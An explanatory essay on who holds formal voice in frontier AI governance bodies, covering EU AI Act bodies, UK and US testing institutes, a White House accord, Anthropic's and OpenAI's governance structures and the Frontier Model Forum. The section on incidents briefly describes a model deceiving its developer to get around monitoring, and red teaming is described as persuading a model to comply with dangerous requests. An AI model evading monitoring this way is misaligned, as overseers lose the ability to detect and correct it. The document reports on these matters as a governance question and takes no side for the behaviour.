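# Who gains a formal voice in AI safety institutions, and why insiders admit them

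## What formal voice is and where decisions about frontier AI are made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. For each model, someone must decide how to test it before release, whether to release it and to whom, and what to do if it causes harm. The company developing the model makes most of these decisions. Regulators, government testing bodies, international organisations and industry groups make some of the rest, and many people outside all these organisations want a say.

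Some people get a say in an institution's decisions informally, through lobbying, publishing or personal acquaintance. Formal voice is a right, under a law, charter, contract or membership rule, to take part in those decisions or to put a case to the institution before it decides. The strongest form is a decision right, which means a vote, a veto or the power to appoint the people who decide. An institution's insiders are the people who hold decision rights in it, and everyone else is an outsider. The same person can therefore be an insider at one institution and an outsider at another. For example, a company director is an insider on her own board but an outsider at the regulator, even if she visits it often.

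No fixed line separates frontier models from the rest. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines them by capability, with no threshold for model size or training compute, and includes the agents built on them (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision). This kind of definition stays usable as models change, but legislators need a more definite line because they have to specify which companies have legal duties.

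### Evaluations, safety institutes and incidents

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might put a model in a simulated computer network and see how far it gets in breaking into other machines, or spend days trying to persuade it to comply with a dangerous request. The second kind of test is usually called red teaming. A third-party evaluator is an organisation independent of the developer that runs such tests.

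An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Several now have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute. These institutes also gather evidence from elsewhere. The UK body, for example, houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review commissioned by the UK government, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on international policy. An institute can have the power to test a model without the authority to stop its release.

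An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operators authorised. Lawmakers disagree about whether an event without harm should count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The EU's AI Act limits "serious incidents" to those that have caused harm, such as a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has since adopted the Californian definition. If a model evades monitoring this way but harms nobody, its developer may have to report it in California but probably doesn't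 have to report it as a serious incident in the EU.

### A ladder of voice

Attempts to grade participation usually start from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which sorted the ways officials involved poor residents in American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes into eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretended to involve residents. On the next three, which Arnstein called tokenism (informing, consultation and placation), residents could listen, speak and even advise, but officials kept the right to decide. Residents could bargain with officials or outvote them only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control). One of Arnstein's cases is a meeting in New Haven about a funding proposal that residents had no part in writing. The organisers asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against a health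 clinic, and presented this as participation in planning.

Several writers have applied Arnstein's ladder to AI. *The Right to AI* (2025) puts ordinary users, who can at most fill in a survey or feedback form, on the lowest of four tiers. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the middle of the ladder, as tokenism, when no enforceable right comes with them. A slightly different set of rungs is more useful for the bodies that govern frontier AI, because outsiders often lack access to the model itself. From lowest to highest, these rungs are a right to information, a right to comment, access to models, membership of a working group, an advisory seat, a vote, and a veto or power of appointment.

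California's SB 53 gives the state a right to information, which obliges someone else to provide it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A right to information isn't strictly a voice, since the recipient may have no chance to respond, but stronger forms of voice are worth little without it.

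A right to comment lets outsiders respond to a draft. In autumn 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, was collecting feedback on a draft questionnaire for organisations that must assess how a high-risk AI system affects fundamental rights. Such a call doesn't guarantee that a comment will change the text, and it is closer to a courtesy than a right unless a law requires it.

An outsider with access to a model can test it instead of reading about it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can appoint an independent expert to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) provides for such appointments. That expert may learn more about the model than almost anyone outside the company and still have no say in the decisions that follow.

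Members of a working group help to work out the detail of a rule or practice. One example is the Signatory Taskforce for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission reports that the taskforce's fourth meeting dealt with the code's chapters on safety and security and on copyright. An advisory seat is broader, and gives its holder a standing place on a body whose opinions the decision-makers may ignore. The AI Act's Advisory Forum is one such body. It gives opinions when asked by the Commission or by the AI Board, which the Commission describes as also advisory.

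A vote's worth depends on what it decides. The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the AI Act, votes on whether to send the regulator a "qualified alert" about a risk from a general-purpose model. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are full. The experts have a real vote, but it decides only whether to warn the regulator. Arnstein also cautioned that where the old elite keeps most of the seats on a board, it can outvote the few poor residents it has let in.

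The strongest forms of formal voice are the veto, which stops a decision that others want, and the power of appointment, which determines who decides. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws lessons about vetoes from nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls. In each, the veto applies at a point where somebody still controls the outcome. Non-proliferation rules, for example, restrict uranium enrichment but leave uranium chemistry open to study. For AI, the obvious such point is the release of a model. The paper also claims that voluntary frameworks consistently fail to constrain motivated actors, but this is harder to establish from three regimes that all have binding rules. The EU's AI Act already contains a more modest veto. *Article 68* requires the Commission to set the scientific panel's rules through the EU's examination procedure, in which a committee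 of member-state representatives votes on the draft and can block it. The Commission appoints the panel's members.

Arnstein conceded that real life might have 150 rungs with blurrier edges, and the order here is rough too. An evaluator with deep access to a model can matter more than an adviser with a title. The same institution can also stand on different rungs for different decisions, which is the idea behind a scale that Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose. It grades how much of a given decision a company or government has handed to a democratic process such as a citizens' assembly:

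- At level 0 the institution decides alone.
- At level 1 the process informs the institution, which interprets the advice as it likes.
- At level 2 the process writes a decision that takes effect by default, unless the institution amends or vetoes it under criteria or a procedure fixed in advance.
- At level 3 the institution loses that veto.
- At level 4 a binding process starts automatically under set conditions, for instance before the deployment of a new model.
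- At level 5 the democratic system also decides when and how to use such processes.

Most actual participation seems to sit low on any of these scales. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that the documents expect stakeholder involvement to rebalance decision power, among other benefits. They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that the main reasons for involving stakeholders in practice were customer value and legal compliance. The survey recruited 99 of the 130 through a paid online panel, so it describes the AI industry at large better than it describes the few frontier developers. Academic projects look similar. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles in which most projects gave participants no influence over core objectives.

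### Three tests of a seat

An institution that claims to have "engaged stakeholders" may have asked for feedback or may have shared power, according to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The title of a seat rarely shows which of these happened. Readers can learn more by asking who appoints the seat's holder, what the institution must do with the holder's opinion, and who can abolish the seat. The EU's scientific panel is a good example to work through because its rules are public and unusually detailed.

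The Commission appoints the panel's members, and first did so in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It must hold a public call with stated criteria, and members must be independent of every AI provider. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission may dismiss any who no longer meet the conditions. The Commission also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation. An expert who hopes to be reappointed has some reason to stay on good terms with the Commission, although the AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone.

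Most of what the panel produces is non-binding advice, but a qualified alert has more force. Members can prepare one on their own initiative, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has two weeks from receiving it to decide whether to act. It can start a request for information, an evaluation or other measures against the developer, or it can close the alert. The panel can therefore force a decision but cannot control what the AI Office decides. The AI Office can also delay the deadline by asking for more information, because the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and it does not count as complete until the Office receives the answer.

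Under the same European Commission regulation, a third of the panel can back a request for a developer's documents, and the AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. The regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. The office has two weeks to deal with either, counted from when the alert or request is complete. It has no deadline for responding to panel discussions, such as the special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents of loss of control of models.

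The panel is best protected against abolition. The AI Act itself requires a panel, so the Commission could not abolish it unless the EU's legislators changed the Act. The Commission could seek to change the panel's maximum size or its procedures, which are set in the implementing regulation, but it would need to go back through the member states' committee.

The AI developer Anthropic ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, in which a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for a model to follow. Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. It also used one of the principles to train a deployed model. Ovadya and colleagues describe the exercise as informing the company's work, which corresponds to level 1 on their scale. The participants had some effect, but they had no way to make Anthropic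 adopt the other principles, and a level 1 process takes place only when the company wants one.

### Public goods and club goods

Outsiders often want what the institution produces rather than a seat in it. Whether they can get the product without joining depends on what sort of good it is.

A public good benefits everyone at once, and nobody can easily exclude others from it. Published test results are an example. Once a safety institute posts its finding that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards, developers, regulators and journalists in any country can use it, and one reader's use takes nothing from another's. A club good doesn't run out either, but its members can exclude others. In a private exchange of vulnerability reports between AI companies, for example, each member learns of the weaknesses that the others have found, while companies outside the exchange learn nothing. The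 secrecy also has a safety purpose, since attackers could exploit a weakness that nobody has fixed yet.

Anyone can read a published test result, so everyone has a reason to let someone else pay for the test. A club can require a contribution from anyone who wants to join. Its insiders also have something they can withhold from outsiders, so they have to decide whom to admit.

Public access to AI safety information varies. The EU panel's opinions go on a public website, except where publication would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or the Union's strategic interests. The World Internet Conference calls its annual reports a public good, which is reasonable because they are freely available. Incident information is harder to get. Of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and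 sharing near misses, the events that almost caused harm.

### Which institution decides what

A vote in one body can matter less than a comment in another, because institutions differ in the consequences a developer faces for ignoring them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a statute and still carry no penalty. The EU has a binding AI Act, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute and many of its binding rules come from state law. The international summits that began at Bletchley in 2023 have produced declarations and voluntary company commitments. Governments can decline to sign the declarations, as the United States and the United Kingdom did at the Paris summit in 2025.

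The main kinds of institution divide the decisions roughly as follows.

| Kind of institution | Decision it makes | Does the decision bind developers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company board and executives | Whether to train, release, restrict or withdraw a model, and which outsiders may test it | Yes, within that company |
| Legislature | What developers must do, disclose and report | Yes |
| Regulator | Whether to demand information, evaluate a model or take other measures | Yes, within its legal powers |
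| AI safety institute | Which models and risks to test, and what to report about them | Not by testing alone |
| Advisory panel or forum | What to recommend, and sometimes whether to raise an alert | No |
| Standards body | How to carry out a test or document a safeguard | Only where a law or contract relies on the standard |
| Industry group | Which practices and information members share | Members only, as far as its rules go |
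| UN body or other international organisation | Common definitions, assessments and recommendations | Usually not |
| Summit | The text of declarations and voluntary commitments | No |

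## Who holds places in government AI bodies

EU law specifies who may sit on each of the EU's AI bodies, down to the number of scientific experts from each country. In the United Kingdom and the United States, ministers or the president have set up comparable bodies by announcement and picked the people to run them. Outsiders therefore have many more seats in the EU, and those seats are harder to take away. Nearly all of these seats are advisory, though, and one office of the European Commission still makes the decisions about frontier models.

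### The EU's AI Office and AI Board

The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and is also responsible for guidelines and codes of practice, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026). In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the office also supervise AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and systems from any company that makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Influence over the office would matter more with this larger caseload.

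*Article 65* of the EU AI Act gives each of the 27 member states one representative on the AI Board. Each government designates its own representative for a three-year term, renewable once. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority (18 votes), and one of them chairs it. Only the representatives can vote. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes part as an observer, and the AI Office also attends.

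The AI Office still has a good deal of influence over the Board's work, because it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. The Act sets no minimum number of meetings, and the office convenes them when the chair asks. The Board can't order the office to investigate a model, but it does have a right to some information. When the scientific panel sends an alert, the office must inform the Board before using its powers, and it must report regularly on the panel's requests for developers' documents. Governments have more power in the separate committee that votes on the Commission's implementing rules.

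People outside government attend the Board by invitation. It can invite experts case by case, and members of the advisory forum can attend some of its meetings and sub-groups as observers. A member state may also make its representative the contact point for stakeholders such as national charities and companies, though they have no right to an answer.

### The advisory forum

Organised interests sit mostly in the advisory forum. The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants, or about one in four. *Article 67*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between small firms and larger ones. It sets no fixed share for any group, so the Commission decides what counts as balanced.

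Five organisations have permanent seats on the forum and don't need to apply. They are the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. A civil-society group gets a two-year term, which it can renew once. The standards bodies also have influence outside the forum, since companies can use European technical standards to show that they comply with parts of the Act.

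The forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to FRA (2026), and must meet at least twice a year. Each of its 174 members will get little time in a full meeting, so most of the useful work will probably happen in sub-groups, which the forum can set up as it likes. The forum also elects two co-chairs and writes its own rules of procedure.

The forum's weakness is that it can only advise. But it must publish an annual report on its activities, which could be a useful outlet for members who think the Commission has ignored their advice.

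### The scientific panel

The panel's experts serve in a personal capacity, but nationality affects who is appointed. The European Commission must appoint between one and three nationals of each member state, and of each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area, if enough suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The Commission's list of members fills all 60 permitted places. Every member state has at least one national on it, Iceland and Norway have one each, and 11 experts come from elsewhere, one short of the maximum. They include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and experts from the United States, China, Egypt and Ukraine.

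The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk, as chair and Nicolas Moës, a Belgian specialist in AI policy, as vice-chair. Most of the experts work in universities, while others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society. None may have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence.

This condition matters most for people from third-party evaluators, which often test models under agreements with the developers. Marius Hobbhahn, co-founder of the evaluator Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, co-founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, are both on the panel. A stricter rule would have kept out people with recent experience of testing frontier models, and few people have that experience. The Commission has to judge which ties are too close, and it must publish each expert's declaration of interests so that others can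 check its judgement.

The European Commission's text of *Article 90* allows the panel to issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk", a class with extra duties. The AI Office can close the alert, but if it launches a measure, the panel's secretariat must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors to advise the Commission on it, which gives the panel some influence over what happens next.

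Some less visible rules also give the AI Office control over the panel. The office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, and the panel can't adopt or update its rules of procedure without the secretariat's agreement. If the office obtains documents from a developer at the panel's request, only the rapporteur and contributors for that task can see them, and only for a limited time. The European Commission's regulation provides fees for tasks the office requests, but none for alerts that experts prepare on their own initiative, so an expert who wants to issue one has to build the case and persuade half the panel without pay.

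The panel offers outsiders one way to contribute. If at least three members ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with stakeholders to gather evidence, including for an alert. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. The regulation sets no minimum number of panel meetings.

### Who drafted the code of practice

The EU's code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act, so anyone who helped to draft it had a chance to shape those duties in practice. The Act allows the AI Office to invite model providers and national authorities to take part in drawing up a code, but gives civil society, academia and the rest of industry the lesser role of supporting the process.

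Drafting of the code began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, who were split into four working groups and had no vote on the text. The AI Office picked independent chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote three drafts, collected written comments on them and finished the code in July 2025.

Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the Commission justified by saying that the code was mainly addressed to providers. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that the workshops gave large companies privileged access. They argued that civil-society participants could do little in the plenary sessions beyond posting questions online and voting for one another's. The Commission's reason is a good one for asking providers whether a measure would work, but a much weaker one for hearing them separately,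 because providers also gain from lighter duties and nobody else was there to challenge their claims.

For the largest group of participants, the role ended when the code was finished. Companies that sign the code can keep talking to the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. Four of the working group chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting, Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald, now have a longer-lasting place on the scientific panel. A fairly small group of experts therefore recurs across these bodies, though the Commission may simply have wanted the same expertise in both.

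### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without an Act of Parliament, so it began with no legal rules on who runs it, whom it must consult or what it must publish. The government set up its predecessor, a taskforce led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was able to give the institute its present name and narrow its focus to security risks such as cyber-attacks and weapons without Parliament's approval.

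The UK AI Safety Institute's early leaders came from both government and AI companies. Oliver Ilott, the first director, was a senior civil servant. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI. Former employees don't represent their old companies, and an institute that tests frontier models needs people who know how developers build them. But people from AI companies still found it easier than other outsiders to get positions there.

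The seven-member external advisory board that the taskforce named in September 2023 shows a similar pattern. Bengio and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, provided the technical expertise. Another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a doctor who chaired the body that represents the medical royal colleges. The others were the prime minister's representative and three senior national-security figures, including the director of GCHQ, the UK's signals-intelligence agency. No trade union, consumer group or civil-liberties organisation had a seat.

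These positions were weak by the three tests of a seat. The government chose the advisers, could ignore their advice without giving reasons, and could disband the board at any time. The institute is in a similar position with developers, since it tests their unreleased models by agreement. Its influence can be considerable, but it comes from the institute's knowledge and ministers' trust, neither of which gives anyone outside the government a right to be heard.

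### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department created it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, without a statute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been a White House economic adviser. She left in February 2025, soon after the change of president.

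In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute. He said it would serve as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, with an emphasis on national security and American competitiveness. The change illustrates the third test, because one official could rewrite the body's purpose, and anyone who had relied on its earlier safety remit had no procedure for objecting. Companies, universities and non-profits can join a NIST consortium that works on testing methods, but membership doesn't give them a vote on the center's decisions.

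### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump was the only signatory who represented the public. Several others attended the meeting but didn't sign, among them Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two executives of the software company Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon are significant omissions because both develop models and rent computing power to other developers.

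The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement creates no common, government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Auditors gain a place in the process, but each company chooses its own.

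The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings may matter more than the audits, because the accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. If Congress did so, six companies would have written the first draft of rules that also bind their competitors. Smaller developers, independent evaluators and the public would have a say only after the main choices had been drafted.

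### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, leads it. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* also lists as members Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members too.

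All six are government officials, and none is an AI researcher or comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Three have business backgrounds close to the technology industry. Vance worked in venture capital before he entered politics. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was chief business officer at Uber. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role.

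Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This outreach gives them less than a right to comment. A consumer group can't insist on a meeting or on seeing a draft of the report. Some of the AI companies have other routes to the government. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, also advises the president on AI, as does David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was previously Trump's AI "czar".

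The force has since become the government's channel to the signatories. On 3 December its members met representatives of the six companies, with SpaceX attending in place of its subsidiary xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Public deadlines help journalists and legislators notice when a company falls behind, but they don't give anyone the power to make it catch up.

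A second task force, in the Justice Department, also has only officials as members. The department announced it on 5 November, and two senior officials lead it on behalf of the attorney general. The other members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force will recommend enforcement priorities and advise on laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". A company under investigation can argue its case through lawyers, but people harmed by an AI system have no part in setting those priorities.

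The table applies the three tests to the main bodies and arrangements.

| Body or arrangement | Who fills the places | What decision-makers must do with its views | Who can abolish it | Places for people outside government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Board | Each member state picks one representative | Inform it before acting on an alert; they need not follow its advice | EU legislators | Observers, by invitation |
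| EU advisory forum | The Commission picks 174 members; five organisations sit permanently | Nothing binding | EU legislators | Advisory seats for industry, civil society and academia |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission picks up to 60 experts after an open call | Decide whether to act on an alert, normally within two weeks | EU legislators | Seats for independent experts, with a vote on alerts |
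| Drafting of the EU code of practice | The AI Office picked the chairs and admitted participants | The chairs could accept or reject comments | It ended with the finished code | Nearly 1,000 participants, with extra sessions for model providers |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | No legal duty to follow its findings | The government | Advisers chosen by the government |
| US CAISI | The Commerce Department | No legal duty to follow its findings | The administration, as it has no founding statute | Working with it on tests and methods, without a vote |
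| White House Accord | Six companies signed; each hires its own auditor | Fix the problems that auditors find, as a voluntary promise | Any signatory can stop complying | Auditors, at the company's choice |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Nothing binding | The president | None; officials contact outside groups |

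## Who controls company boards and industry safety bodies

In most companies the shareholders elect a board of directors, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Who could stop a frontier developer's managers from releasing a model therefore depends partly on who elects its directors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its shareholder votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. The founders of these companies can replace directors who disagree with them.

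Anthropic and OpenAI have each given power over the board to a separate body that is supposed to protect the company's mission. These bodies are the nearest thing the industry has to an outside veto, although both have close ties to the companies they oversee.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its 2023 announcement of the trust, that this legal form wasn't enough. It lets directors put safety ahead of profit, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. Members of the public who might suffer from a dangerous model have no contract with Anthropic, so they can't bargain with it either.

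Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder, a trust whose special share, the Class T stock, lets it elect and remove some of the directors. This power grew in stages, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority of the board within four years. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October ahead of its stock market listing, the "Class T directors" now make up that majority. The share generally carries no other vote. It also has no economic rights, so the trustees don't gain if a risky release raises the share price.

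The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is weaker than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of an Associated Press story, says that the trust alone elects three of the seven directors and the other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove this director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. In a serious dispute with the founders, the trust could therefore be sure of choosing only three directors, and the seventh, whom both sides had accepted, would have the deciding vote.

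Nasdaq normally requires a nominating committee to be independent of management. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and that it is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on the committee. The exemption that results from the trust's control thus gives management a way to limit that control.

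The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). It would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to do so.

The seven co-founders control most of the other votes. Under the listing plan, a company they own receives one Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors outside the trust's control. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to cast the share's votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Public investors get ordinary shares and cannot outvote the founders while the Class F share exists. Once most of the founders have left, that share disappears and the board splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard to replace the whole board quickly.

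Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic says they do so in consultation with the company. In January 2026 they appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute. Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left at the same time. CIOL, an Indian technology news site, reports that they had helped appoint two directors, Jay Kreps and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings.

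The change left three trustees: Cuéllar, the global-health executive Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. Paul Christiano, the only AI safety researcher among the original five, had left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds fit that description, but a trustee who isn't a machine-learning researcher can still replace a director who ignores such researchers.

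The trust is also easier to change than a government body established by statute. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree most changes with the board or the other shareholders, but it included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust's power grows. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew attention to this clause early on. It also noted that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but the public can't.

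Mowshowitz concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders will receive a separate class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters. If he is right, the arrangement protects the company's mission well against a takeover or impatient outside investors, but much less well against poor judgement by the founders when their staff agree with them.

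No public dispute between the trust and management has tested these arrangements. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Benefit to humanity is also much harder to measure than profit, so directors could defend a wide range of decisions as serving the mission.

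### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's structure has already failed one test. In November 2023 the board of its non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had full legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision.

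In October 2025 OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The foundation's control came from these rights rather than from its shareholding, which was then about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's.

The restructuring also gave two elected officials a say. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a memorandum of understanding with the company. Delaware's, Kathleen Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on terms that included the following:

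- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave the shareholders' financial interests out of it.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the foundation. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair must be a foundation director and may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.
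- Within a year, at least two foundation directors, including the chair, must not be on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee can halt a release, which gives it more power than any expert body in the EU, the United Kingdom or the United States. When the company restructured, the committee's chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others, including Altman, sat on both boards, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The requirement for a second director who is not on the company's board improves this a little, but the foundation's directors still choose their own successors.

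The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, and a halted release could reduce the money available for its charitable work. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions addresses this conflict, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether directors had followed it. The attorneys general are best placed to ask, because they can go to court and don't depend on OpenAI for their jobs. Advance notice gives them time to object to a change, but doesn't give them the right to approve it.

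OpenAI has argued for keeping release decisions inside companies. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for democratic governments to set the rules, and for CAISI, the US government's testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under this plan, the foundation's committee would still hold the only veto designed specifically for OpenAI's releases.

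### The Frontier Model Forum

A trust or foundation can restrain one company, but it can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model. Developers therefore also cooperate through industry bodies. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The founders required each member to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The first requirement excludes universities, charities, third-party evaluators and most AI companies. The second is vague enough to leave existing members considerable discretion over a rival's application.

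Outsiders can still benefit from the Forum, which publishes technical reports and helped set up a fund that gives grants to independent AI safety researchers. But these researchers have no vote on what the members do. Under an agreement announced in 2025, members also share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This exchange is a club good, and developers outside the Forum have no right to it. The Forum can't fine a member that ignores its advice.

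### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

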